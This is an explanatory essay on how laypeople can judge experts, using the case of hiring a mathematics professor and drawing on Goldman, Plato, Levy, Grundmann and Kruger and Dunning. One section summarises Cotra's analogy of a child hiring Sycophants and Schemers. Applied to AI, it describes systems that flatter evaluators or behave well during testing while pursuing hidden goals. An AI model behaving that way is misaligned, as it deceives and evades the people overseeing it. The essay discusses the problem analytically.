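# Hiring a mathematics professor: how people who are not experts can judge those who are

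## What does the comparison with hiring a mathematics professor claim?

The comparison with hiring a mathematics professor illustrates a problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The problem is how people can choose whom to rely on in a subject they do not understand. Plato asked how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and patients still face the problem when they pick a surgeon, as do jurors when two forensic scientists contradict each other. Mathematics is an unusually clear example because a false theorem looks just like a true one to a non-expert, while even someone who knows no engineering can see that a bridge has fallen down.

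Suppose someone who knows only school arithmetic has to hire a mathematics professor. A hundred people apply, and all of them talk fluently about their theorems, fill the whiteboard with symbols and take questions politely. Some are mathematicians. Others have learned little more than the vocabulary, and a few of these sincerely believe they have proved something important. The person hiring can't tell the two groups apart by listening to them.

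In practice, universities let mathematicians judge mathematicians. The scenario removes the mathematicians who would judge, to see what the hirer could do without them. It also assumes the hirer can't study mathematics for ten years first. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imposes the same restriction on his laypeople, who lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to decide.

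### What the hirer has to find out

The hirer has three separate questions to answer: whether an applicant is competent, whether the applicant is honest, and whether the work they go on to produce is good. A crank who has spent thirty years on a hopeless proof may be sincere, and a brilliant mathematician may hide a gap in an argument from an employer who will never find it. Competent and honest mathematicians also make mistakes, so the hirer couldn't vouch for any particular result even after choosing the right person.

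Evidence on one of these points may not bear on another. For example, a doctorate is evidence of competence but hardly any evidence of honesty. Goldman similarly distinguishes a speaker's ability and opportunity to know the truth from the speaker's sincerity in reporting it. The employer may also never learn whether the professor's work was good. Economists call something a credence good if its buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. Ten years of a professor's research is a credence good for an employer who cannot understand it.

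### Some terms

A *domain* is the subject matter in which someone claims expertise, such as number theory or cardiology. A *layperson* is someone who doesn't know enough about a domain to judge claims in it by their content. A cardiologist, for example, is a layperson in number theory. Philosophers often write "novice" instead of "layperson".

Goldman defines an *expert* as someone who has far more true beliefs in the domain than most people have, and the skill to work out true answers to new questions. An expert must hold a substantial body of truths, not just be slightly less wrong than everybody else, though Goldman admits that the threshold is vague. A *reputational expert* is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. The hirer wants expertise, but reputation is what the hirer can easily find out about.

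Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". Every field has primary questions, such as whether a certain conjecture is true, and secondary questions, such as what evidence exists and how prominent researchers have reacted to it. An expert in the weaker sense knows the secondary material thoroughly but may be largely wrong on the primary questions. The hirer should be wary of this sense, because such a person would probably interview very well.

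An *esoteric* claim is one whose truth only experts in the domain can assess. An *exoteric* claim is one whose truth a layperson can assess, at once or later. People can understand a claim and still be unable to assess it. For example, anyone who knows school arithmetic can understand the statement that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and can try a few cases. The statement is still esoteric for them, because no number of successful cases would prove it. Whether a claim is esoteric can also change over time. Goldman's example is a forecast that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but those in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking at the sky.

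A *cue* is any observable sign, such as a degree or a confident manner, that a layperson uses as evidence of competence. A *credential* is a statement by a third party, the *certifier*, that someone is competent in a domain. An *outcome check* is a test of the finished result, such as starting a repaired car, that a layperson can carry out or witness without understanding the work that produced the result.

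### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The hirer wants an expert in mathematics and must choose among applicants, only some of whom are experts.
2. What separates mathematical work from an imitation of it is that the claims are true and the proofs are valid.
3. Those claims are esoteric, so the hirer cannot assess them.
4. Applicants who are not experts can produce talk and papers that look the same to the hirer, and the salary gives them a reason to.
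5. Therefore the hirer's own judgement of the work does not separate the experts from the rest.
6. Therefore, unless something other than that judgement helps, the hirer will do about as well as someone drawing a name from a hat.
7. Nothing else can help, because any other evidence is itself esoteric, or is just as easy for a non-expert to produce, or comes from people whose competence the hirer would have to judge in the same way.
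8. Therefore a layperson cannot choose well.

Step 6 is the weak claim that a layperson will choose badly unless something other than their own judgement of the work helps them. Step 8 is the strong claim that a layperson cannot choose well at all. People often summarize both by saying that it takes an expert to pick an expert, but getting from the weak claim to the strong one requires step 7.

The weak claim is hard to reject, because a mathematician doing the hiring would have somewhere to begin. Goldman reports the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists judge each other, which Kitcher calls calibration. They compare a colleague's opinions with their own, then rely on the colleagues who come out well to assess people further away. The hirer has no mathematical opinions to compare. The hirer also gets no help from the principle, held by the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard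 Foley, that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. If a hundred applicants each claim to be the best candidate, that principle supports them all equally.

Step 7 makes the much stronger claim that no outside evidence exists, so one good source of such evidence would refute it. Goldman compares the layperson with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no opinion about who committed it, but can still learn from other people whether each witness was at the scene, and can hear the results of an eyesight test. The comparison shows that judging a source and judging what the source says are different tasks, though it leaves open whether such convenient evidence exists for mathematicians.

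Philosophers have debated a version of step 7. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that this overlooks the reasons a layperson can have for trusting the expert. The hirer may not know why a theorem is true but still have grounds for thinking that a particular applicant does. Goldman looks for such grounds in the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past records, and calls the result "decidedly mixed". This supports the weak claim, since he thinks the layperson's position is often daunting but sometimes better.

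### How much a cue is worth

A cue can be outside evidence of just this sort, and its *likelihood ratio* measures how good the evidence is. The ratio is how often competent people show the cue, divided by how often incompetent people show it. At a ratio of 1 the cue is worthless, however impressive it looks. Above 1 it counts in an applicant's favour, and below 1 it counts against. Goldman uses a ratio of the same kind to work out how much one expert's agreement adds to another's opinion. For hiring, the rule is:

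odds of competence after seeing the cue = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 10 of the 100 applicants are competent, so an applicant picked at random has a 10% chance of being competent. Suppose that 80% of the competent applicants seem confident, and so do 60% of the rest. Then 8 competent and 54 incompetent applicants seem confident, and a confident applicant has an 8 in 62 chance of being competent, or about 13%. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, roughly 1.3, so the hirer learns almost nothing from an applicant's confidence. Perhaps confidence seems like a good sign because most competent applicants have it, but most of the others have it too.

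Now suppose that 99% of the competent applicants hold a doctorate in mathematics, against 5% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19.8. The expected numbers of doctorate holders are 9.9 competent applicants and 4.5 incompetent ones, so an applicant with a doctorate has a 9.9 in 14.4 chance of being competent, or about 69%. Nearly a third of such appointments would still be bad, but the hirer's chance of choosing a competent applicant would rise from 10% to 69% without the hirer reading any mathematics. If real rates were anything like these, step 7 would be false.

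The hirer also does not know the rates. A doctorate is strong evidence almost entirely because only 5% of incompetent applicants can produce one. If half of them could, perhaps because the hirer cannot tell a university from a business that sells diplomas, the chance that an applicant with a doctorate is competent would fall from 69% to 18%. At the original rates, the chance would also fall, to about 17%, if only 1 applicant in 100 were competent instead of 10. A generous salary might lower the share of competent applicants in this way by attracting more pretenders.

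The direct way to measure the rates is to sort a large group of applicants into competent and incompetent, then count the doctorates in each group. But the hirer cannot do this sorting. The strong claim therefore returns as a doubt about whether a layperson can know how well any cue indicates competence. To answer it, the hirer needs either a count by somebody else, whom the hirer then has to trust, or results that a layperson can see.

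### A stranger, a king and an heir

Goldman gives an example that involves a mathematics professor but not hiring. A passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition to a listener who understands it but has never considered whether it is plausible. Goldman writes that whether the listener is justified in accepting it surely depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor the listener knows or a nine-year-old child. The proposition is the same in both cases, so the difference in credibility comes entirely from facts about the speaker.

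The street example isolates the kind of evidence that step 7 rules out, but it does not show that the hirer can get any, because the listener already knows which speaker is the professor. A companion example comes closer to showing this. Someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describing the make and colour of each passing car, then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The listener has checked none of the descriptions and now has no reason to believe any of them. One exoteric fact, such as the blindfold, can be enough to discredit a claim to knowledge, even where no single fact would establish one.

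Wentworth (2020), in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, argues that no amount of money would solve the problem. Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people alive, died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two children from the disease by scratching their arms and rubbing in pus from a cow with cowpox, a much milder infection. The king could have paid any price for the method, but he had no way to tell it apart from everything that faith healers and experts on the bodily humours were offering. Wentworth thinks that rich people today have the same problem. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos could not distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely.

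Wentworth's model for this is a chemical reaction. The Haber process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and with only a few grams of hydrogen it will yield only a few grams of ammonia, however many tons of nitrogen go in. Money is the nitrogen. His conclusion is the strong claim in nearly pure form: "Knowledge cannot be outsourced; we must understand things ourselves." He has applied the same thought to plans for handing research on AI safety over to AI systems, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*

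The conclusion depends on Wentworth's stated condition that non-experts cannot tell expertise from noise. The smallpox story makes this believable for the medicine of 1774. Jesty had no credentials and only one family as evidence, and the court physicians, the reputational experts of the day, would probably have advised against him. It took another twenty years for Edward Jenner to popularise the technique. Unlike the professor scenario, the story shows a field in which credentials were misleading. It is weaker support for the claim that knowledge can never be outsourced. A king who had thought of it could have paid for a trial of the rival remedies and counted who fell ill without knowing any medical theory, whereas someone hiring a mathematician has nothing similar to count.

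Wentworth's false claimants may just be mistaken. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) tells a hiring story that adds applicants who lie. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make a parent's decisions about schools and dentists. The child can't see résumés or check references, and has to design an interview or work trial to choose among the applicants. The money attracts many of them, including three types: Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

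The child could ask all the applicants for their plans and pick the one that makes most sense. But a plan that makes sense to an eight-year-old may be a terrible one, and a Schemer can recite any plan. The child could instead demonstrate how to make the decisions and hire the adult whose decisions match best, but if this works, the new chief executive will have the judgement of an eight-year-old. Or the child could let several adults run the company for a trial period and keep whoever brought in the most money or happiness. Sycophants would do well in the trial, and a Schemer would behave until it was over.

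As the matching test shows, laypeople who choose people for agreeing with them limit how good those people can be. The failure of the trial period is more troubling, because a trial period is an outcome check. Unlike smallpox, job applicants know they are being tested, so a dishonest one can do good work until the day of the appointment. Competence makes this worse, since an able Schemer is harder to catch and can do more harm.

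Cotra wrote the story to explain a worry about AI. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, and if the system is more capable than they are, they may be judging it much as the child judges the adults. (*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks those people could not judge unaided.) She says the analogy is imperfect. It is also limited as support for the strong claim, because she stipulates that the child has no résumés or references. The story can show how badly things go without outside evidence, which is the weak claim.

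In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky retells the story and suggests two ways to help the child. The child might limit the authority of whoever gets the job, so that a bad choice does less harm. Or the candidates might evaluate and criticise one another until the child only has to verify basic factual claims. Karnofsky offers these as hopes, and the second depends on the candidates' disagreements eventually being settled by facts that an eight-year-old can check.

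## Must you know a subject to recognise who knows it?

The saying that it takes an expert to pick an expert is a short version of an argument that Plato wrote down about 2,400 years ago. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and his companions try to define a virtue whose Greek name translators render as "temperance" or "wisdom". One of them, Critias, proposes that it is knowledge of knowledge itself. A person with this virtue might know no medicine or mathematics, but could tell who knows something and who only seems to. Such a person sounds like the ideal hirer. Socrates asks whether they could really tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one, and argues that they could not:

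1. Each branch of knowledge has its own subject. Medicine is knowledge of health and disease.
2. Critias's wise person has knowledge about knowledge, but none about health and disease.
3. So the wise person can tell at most that a doctor knows something, and cannot tell what it is.
4. A doctor differs from a pretender in knowing about health and disease.
5. To test for that difference, one must ask whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true, and whether what the doctor does about them is right.
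6. Only someone who knows medicine can answer either question.
7. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender.

Socrates extends the conclusion to every other profession. A practitioner, Plato has him say, will recognise only fellow practitioners of the same art.

Socrates is arguing against Critias's definition here, on the grounds that a virtue would be of little use if it didn't help people detect a quack. The dialogue ends without a definition that satisfies anyone, so it is hard to say whether Plato thought patients were helpless. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which allows two ways of testing a doctor, both of which require medical knowledge. Socrates doesn't consider asking who trained the doctor, or counting how many of the doctor's patients recover.

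In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the famous oratory teacher Gorgias says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and talked them into treatment when the doctor could not. He boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city doctor, the assembly would choose the orator. Socrates gets him to admit that this works only on an audience that knows no medicine. The orator doesn't need to know medicine either, as long as he can make ignorant people think he knows more than the doctor.

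This is worse than the conclusion of the *Charmides*. A hirer who can't tell the candidates apart does as well as someone choosing at random, whereas Gorgias's assembly reliably picks the wrong man. Persuasiveness would then have a likelihood ratio below 1. In an invented example, 10 of 100 applicants are competent, and 30% of the competent ones are persuasive, compared with 60% of the rest. Then 3 competent and 54 incompetent applicants are persuasive, so a hirer who chooses at random among them has about a 5% chance of getting a competent one, about half the chance of choosing at random from all 100. Experiments are needed to show how often real audiences make this mistake.

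A puzzle in a third dialogue, the *Meno*, seems to show that looking for an expert is either unnecessary or hopeless. Meno asks how people can look for something if they don't know what it is, since they wouldn't recognise it when they found it. Applied to looking for a mathematician, the puzzle is that people who know mathematics don't need one, and people who don't know mathematics will never recognise one.

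Mathematicians hire other mathematicians because even someone who knows the subject doesn't have time to do all the work in it. People who don't know the subject may still be able to recognise an expert, because a partial description can be enough to identify someone. A traveller can find a driver she has never met at the airport because he is holding a card with her name on it. She could no longer rely on the card if other people had a reason to write her name on one.

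### Trust without reasons

Modern philosophers usually start from the fact that people learn things from experts. Even Hardwig, who called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, accepted this in his papers of 1985 and 1991. In his view, a patient can know that she has a kidney infection because a doctor told her, even though she lacks the doctor's reasons. Goldman notes that Hardwig first writes "at least partially blind" in the 1991 paper and then drops the qualifier. The qualifier matters because partly blind trust could still be better or worse founded. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy spells out the consequence, which is that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but were lucky to trust the right ones.

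Burge and Foley try to avoid this result by arguing that everyone has a default right to believe what they hear. Goldman thinks they do so partly because the alternative looks hopeless, since nobody has personally checked enough of what other people say to infer that people are generally reliable. Burge holds that the right doesn't depend on experience. Foley distinguishes the fundamental authority that everyone's opinions have from derivative authority, which a speaker has when the listener has reason to think the speaker is especially well placed to know.

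The default right can't settle a disagreement between two experts, for the same reason it can't narrow down a hundred applicants. If one doctor recommends an operation and another says it would kill the patient, she has to break the tie with something she learns about the doctors or about what other people think. In Foley's terms, she needs derivative authority, so she still has to find reasons to rely on one person more than another.

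Even a single expert may fall outside the default. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that philosophers have mostly studied cases like a stranger giving directions, where the speaker has no special knowledge and no motive to mislead. He focuses on what he calls strategic expertise contexts, where both sides know that one of them understands the subject far better, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. A job interview fits this description well, as do Guerrero's examples of a salesperson, a doctor explaining why an operation went badly and a scientist asking for a grant.

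Guerrero argues that the default right no longer holds in such contexts. He also doubts that a true belief acquired in one counts as knowledge, because the expert could easily have said something false without the layperson noticing. He and his opponents disagree about how common these contexts are, and he admits that neither side has good data. But the hirer can see without a general theory of testimony that applicants for a well-paid post have a motive to exaggerate.

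### Judging the claim and judging the person

In his reply to Hardwig, Goldman labels an expert's reasons for a conclusion R, and a layperson's reasons for trusting the expert R\*. He suggests five places to look for R\*:

1. When experts argue with each other, a layperson may notice that one of them has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't.
2. Other experts may agree with one side more than with the other.
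3. Third parties may vouch for an expert's competence, for example by awarding a degree.
4. An expert may have an interest or a bias that favours one answer.
5. An expert may have a record of past claims that turned out true or false.

He doesn't claim that the list is complete, or that a layperson will always find something useful on it.

The idea of R\* helps to locate the mistake in Socrates's argument. Step 6 is true if it means that only someone who knows medicine can judge a diagnosis by examining it. But step 7 is about recognising doctors, and Socrates gets there by assuming, in step 5, that the only way to test a doctor is to test what the doctor says and does about disease. That assumption is the mistake, because medical competence has causes and effects that people can observe without knowing any medicine. For instance, doctors spend years at medical school, and they send their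 own children to colleagues they think are good.

People already judge instruments this way. Nobody can feel the difference between 71 and 74 degrees Celsius, but a cook can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures she knows, and then rely on it at temperatures she can't verify. So it is not true in general that you must have a competence to recognise it.

This doesn't give the hirer any evidence yet. The cook has to know the temperatures at which ice melts and water boils, and anyone who relies on a medical degree has to know that medical schools train doctors and that the school is real. A layperson might get these facts about schools wrong, even though they aren't facts about disease.

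The answer also depends on what the hirer is trying to recognise. Guerrero asks about competence, honesty and the truth of particular claims, and also whether someone is more expert than a rival. A doctorate may show that an applicant is a mathematician without showing which of two mathematicians is better.

In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a subject than most people, reasons from it more skilfully, and can therefore judge the subject competently. He thinks a layperson can check the first two conditions fairly easily, because anyone who works as a scientist can be presumed to meet them, but finding out whether someone is reliably right is harder.

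Grundmann includes the condition about reasoning because of a case he calls Free Rider. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers all his questions at once. Max can therefore correctly answer almost any mathematical question, though he is plainly no mathematician. An employer who tested Max against a sealed list of correct answers would give him full marks, and might not discover the mistake until Andrew stopped helping him. Even if the employer could verify an answer, that would only be evidence that somebody competent had produced it, and wouldn't show who.

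### Does it take expertise to use the evidence?

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right kind of evidence and that people use them constantly. But he argues that they fail the laypeople who most need them, those with no idea which side to trust, because using each source well requires much of the knowledge these people lack.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if the experts are to some degree independent of one another, but no scientist is wholly independent. Scientists rely on co-authors whose work they couldn't repeat, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and Levy doubts that an outsider could tell whether, say, computational linguists or glaciologists defer to each other too much.

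Anyone who asks third parties still has to decide which ones to ask. In long disputes, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Campaigners who set out to spread doubt about climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Past results can be just as hard to interpret. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but this doesn't show that the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. Levy's harder example is the recession of 2008. By one estimate it caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and by another, more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Other research finds that total death rates tend to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on how many people died, a layperson can hardly use the figures to decide which economists were right. Levy raises similar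 doubts about judging experts by their debating skill, which a coach can teach, or by their financial interests, since honest scientists also depend on grants.

Levy compares the layperson with what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on questions in someone else's field, such as a virologist who announces that the costs of a lockdown exceed its benefits. Trespassers are often wrong despite their scientific training, so Levy sees no reason to expect better from a layperson who decides which side is right in a dispute among specialists. He thinks people who discover that they reached a belief this way have a reason to doubt it.

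According to Levy, people use Goldman's sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates and the journals they write for, while someone who trusts different institutions will arrive at different experts by the same steps. People who reject climate science have typically checked credentials, or let a news channel do so, but they started from sources that don't deserve their trust. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, but he thinks it is correct.

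Some psychological research supports him. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with the mechanisms that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier identified in a review of how people assess what others tell them. People give more weight to speakers who had access to the facts, have been right before, hold a view most others share, and have an incentive to be careful. This is close to Goldman's advice, so telling people to follow it may add little.

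However, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also report that whole groups of people depart from these habits in regular ways, and that nobody has yet studied systematically how laypeople choose experts. They criticise Goldman for assuming that laypeople are competent and unbiased within the limits of what they know. If many laypeople are not, some could use the evidence better without learning any science, a possibility that Levy's argument tends to rule out.

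### What can a layperson still do?

Levy draws most of his examples from public disputes that have lasted for years, often because somebody is paying to keep them going. He says that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. This explains why Goldman's sources look weak in the disputes that remain, and suggests that they work well in cases that never become famous. The hundred applicants are a new case, so perhaps nobody has made the easy checks yet. Phoning the university that an applicant claims to have attended might settle the matter in five minutes.

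Elizabeth Anderson thinks laypeople can judge experts even in the famous cases. In a 2011 article, she applied a set of criteria to the dispute over climate change and concluded that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe. One criterion is rank, which rises from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, then to active research, and then to research that has won major grants and awards. Others are honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility. People fail on these if they fake data, quote opponents out of context, avoid peer review, or keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. A further criterion is whether the specialists agree. When people reach the wrong conclusion, Anderson mainly blames political division, which she thinks discourages them from using criteria they are well able to use.

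Some of her criteria are harder to apply than others. Anyone can discover that a journal has retracted a paper because the data were fake. But one has to know what the other data show to discover that a scientist has quoted only the convenient data, and one has to recognise a refutation to see that someone has ignored it. Grundmann adds that signs of dishonesty are good reasons to reject a candidate, but their absence is little reason to appoint one, since plenty of honest people know no mathematics.

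Grundmann's own method has two steps. He wants laypeople to rely on agreement among experts, but they must first know who the experts are. So they start by presuming that members of the scientific community are experts in a minimal sense, and then look for the view that most of those members share. He thinks laypeople can know enough about science to justify the first step. When science works properly, it admits people with training or talent, lets them compete openly and rewards rigour. A layperson who learns that these standards have broken down, as they did when Soviet biology fell under the influence of Trofim Lysenko, should drop the presumption.

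His example is a German television debate. In 2018 German cities were considering banning diesel cars because European law limits nitrogen oxides in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German society of lung specialists relied on an analysis of 400 papers to argue that even lower concentrations harm old and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signatories, arguing that smokers inhale vastly more of these gases and would die within months if small amounts were so dangerous.

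In January 2019 Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a talk show. Both were professors. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, but Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. Viewers didn't know what to think. According to Grundmann, a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown them that Wichmann was doing research on nitrogen oxides, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied them. The great majority of scientific experts also agreed with Wichmann.

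The case shows that useful facts can be easy to find, but a viewer would also have needed to know which ones to use. A professor of lung medicine might not be the right person to ask about gases that people breathe in, even though he sounds like it. To see why, the viewer has to know that epidemiologists study the effects of small doses on large populations and that hospital doctors generally don't. Levy could fairly say that this viewer is using some expertise about how science divides its work, though far less than it would take to read the 400 papers.

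Levy could also say that Grundmann's layperson is merely extending an existing trust in science. Grundmann would agree, since he says that laypeople must begin by trusting science as an institution. They disagree about whether this trust can have grounds of its own. Goldman tentatively suggests a source for such grounds. Small children hear people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano while everyone is looking at it, and may learn from this that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

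If people trust someone because of something they have checked for themselves, they may also have some reason to trust those whom that person relies on. A hirer who can see that a bridge is standing could ask its engineers which mathematicians they rely on. The engineers may know nothing about number theory, and every step in such a chain adds a chance of error. If four steps each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, all four would be sound only about 66% of the time, which would give the hirer some grounds for trust but not certainty.

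Levy would rather improve the evidence than try to improve the people who use it. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges found other ways to vouch for goods and for people's credit. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. In terms of likelihood ratios, the aim is to make cues harder for incompetent people to show, so that the hirer could choose better without becoming cleverer. Levy warns that whoever runs such institutions would have a lot of power and be tempted to abuse it.

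Guerrero reaches a similar conclusion and proposes that a neutral body run a public database of experts, with a file on each one's credentials, past successes and past dishonesty. Experts and members of the public could submit entries and mark existing ones as contested. Courts and journalists could draw names at random, perhaps a hundred at a time, which would stop them from picking a convenient expert and would show roughly how opinion in a field divides. Guerrero admits that it would be hard to fund the body without corrupting it. The database also wouldn't help much if everyone in a field had the same bias.

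Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield have objected that Levy's approach requires people to defer uncritically to anyone who looks like an expert. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they have badly misdescribed his view. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy also discusses Hrishikesh Joshi's claim that laypeople lose their warrant for believing experts unless they see those experts address even poor objections. If Joshi is right, a crank could take away a layperson's grounds for trusting mathematicians by producing bad objections faster than anyone cared to answer them.

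Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik take a different approach, holding that nobody has expert authority unless the non-expert public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, objects that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Whoever is right about authority, the hirer is looking for competence, and public approval can't make someone competent, just as the assembly in the *Gorgias* can appoint the orator city doctor without his knowing any medicine.

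## Can a layperson judge experts by their arguments and manner?

Applicants are usually happy to explain their work, and the hirer can use the explanation in two ways. A hirer who follows the argument and sees that it is correct has what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification* for believing the conclusion. A hirer who can't follow it may still infer how much the applicant knows from the way they argue, and trust the conclusion for that reason. Goldman calls this *indirect argumentative justification*.

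To accept a conclusion on the strength of an argument, the hirer needs good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. In mathematics, judging either usually takes specialist knowledge, and the hirer also won't know what objections a specialist would raise. It is easier for the hirer to reject a bad argument. Suppose an applicant claims to have found two cubes that add up to a third, 6³ + 8³ = 9³. The left side is 216 + 512 = 728 and the right side is 729, so anyone with a calculator can see that the applicant is wrong. But few false proofs contain an error this easy to check, and the hirer would not find a mistake on page 40 of a long proof.

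People who can't check an argument may instead judge it by whether it sounds right. Grundmann thinks this doesn't help, because laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive and false ones plausible.

### Watching how an expert argues

To explain the indirect route, Goldman imagines a debate between two experts, here called Ames and Brandt. Brandt produces what looks like a rebuttal to every piece of evidence Ames offers, while Ames never manages to answer Brandt's evidence. A listener can't tell whether Brandt's rebuttals are true, but a good explanation of the pattern is that Brandt knows more about the subject, and people who know more are more likely to be right. Goldman thinks this gives the listener some reason to believe Brandt, though not a conclusive one. He adds that quick, smooth answers may suggest Brandt has met these points before, but considers them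 a much weaker sign.

Goldman accepts that Brandt's performance may have other explanations, such as a good coach. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they did in the time of Gorgias and the other sophists and still do in courts where two sides compete.

Grundmann goes further and doubts that skill in debate is substantial evidence of expertise. A quack might raise as many objections as a real expert and answer questions just as fast. A layperson could try to count only the good objections and correct answers, but would need to be an expert to recognize them. Grundmann makes the same argument about clear teaching. Astrologers have taught astrology successfully for centuries, in the sense that their pupils could apply it to new cases and teach it to others. Teaching would be better evidence if the pupils ended up with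 real knowledge, but a layperson can't tell whether they did.

A crank may have an answer ready for every objection, while a mathematician may need a week to think about a new one. In the German television debate on diesel fumes, the quick speaker was the one who had never studied them. But Grundmann's argument shows only that a quack can pass the test. Experiments are needed to find out how often quacks pass it compared with experts.

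### Can weak performers recognise good work?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether anyone has done it well. Socrates made a similar argument about doctors, but Kruger and Dunning tested theirs. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question test of English grammar. Each question had a sentence with an underlined phrase, and the students decided whether the phrase was correct or which of four alternatives should replace it.

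Four to six weeks later, the psychologists invited back the 17 students in the lowest-scoring quarter and the 19 in the highest. Each student received the completed tests of five classmates and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The students knew that the five tests covered the same range of scores as the whole group's.

The strong students were better graders. The correlation between their estimates and the real scores averaged 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern of high and low marks, and 0 would mean no relation. Over the five tests, the weak students' estimates were off by an average of about 3.5 questions per test, compared with about 1.8 for the strong students.

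The students then looked at their own tests again and reassessed themselves. The strong students raised their estimates of where they ranked, apparently because they had assumed their classmates were doing equally well and now saw that they weren't. The weak students had seen better work than their own, but did not lower their estimates. Their estimates rose slightly, though the change was small enough to be chance.

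A likely reason is that people grade a test by comparing its answers with the ones they would have given. This is Kitcher's calibration, but done by people whose own opinions are wrong. A student who believes that "between you and I" is correct will mark down a classmate who writes "between you and me" instead of learning from the better answer.

The result is discouraging for someone hiring a mathematician, but it has limits. Even the weak students did better than chance, though they were native or near-native users of the language they were grading, and a hirer who knows no mathematics would probably do worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the students could have learned from marked examples, because nobody told them which answers were right. Judging the answers also required the same skill the students were weak at, recognising correct grammar. In other fields, judging and doing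 can be separate skills, and people who could never cook a good meal can recognise one. The students were judging by content, so the experiment tests the direct route and has little bearing on whether they could have picked the better grammarian from a conversation.

### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

The same paper is much better known for finding that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves, which became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In a study of logical reasoning with 45 students, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than about 12% of the group on average, but guessed that they had done better than 62%. The highest-scoring quarter did better than about 86% and guessed 68%. Critics have argued that much of the effect is a statistical artefact.

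One team, whose work Fortune (2023) describes, invented 1,154 people and gave each a random test score and a random self-assessment. By definition, the lowest-scoring quarter outperform 12.5% of the group on average, but their self-assessments average about 50. They therefore seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 points, even though their self-assessments were random. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes the related criticism that plotting test scores against the gap between self-assessment and test score creates a relation between them, because the score appears on both sides of the comparison.

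Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this in 1999. They agreed that low scorers will nearly always seem to overrate themselves when people's guesses are only loosely related to their scores. But they argued that if this were the whole explanation, high scorers would underrate themselves by just as much, and in their data the low scorers were much further off.

This reply isn't enough, because most people also think they are better than average. The 45 students guessed on average that they were at the 61st percentile. If all of them had guessed 61, the lowest quarter would have overestimated their rank by 49 points and the highest quarter would have underestimated theirs by 25. The real errors were 50 and 18. So the lopsided result could arise if everyone made nearly the same flattering guess, without the weak students having any special defect. The errors also look smaller when measured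 in correct answers instead of rankings. The weak students thought they had 14.2 answers right out of 20 and had 9.6, while the strong students thought they had 14.0 and had 16.9. Scientific American concludes from roughly these figures that neither group was terrible at assessing itself.

However, the simulation doesn't show that weak performers have insight into their abilities. The invented people have none, because their guesses are random, and real people without insight would produce the same graph. The critics have undermined the claim that weak performers know less about their own abilities than strong performers do.

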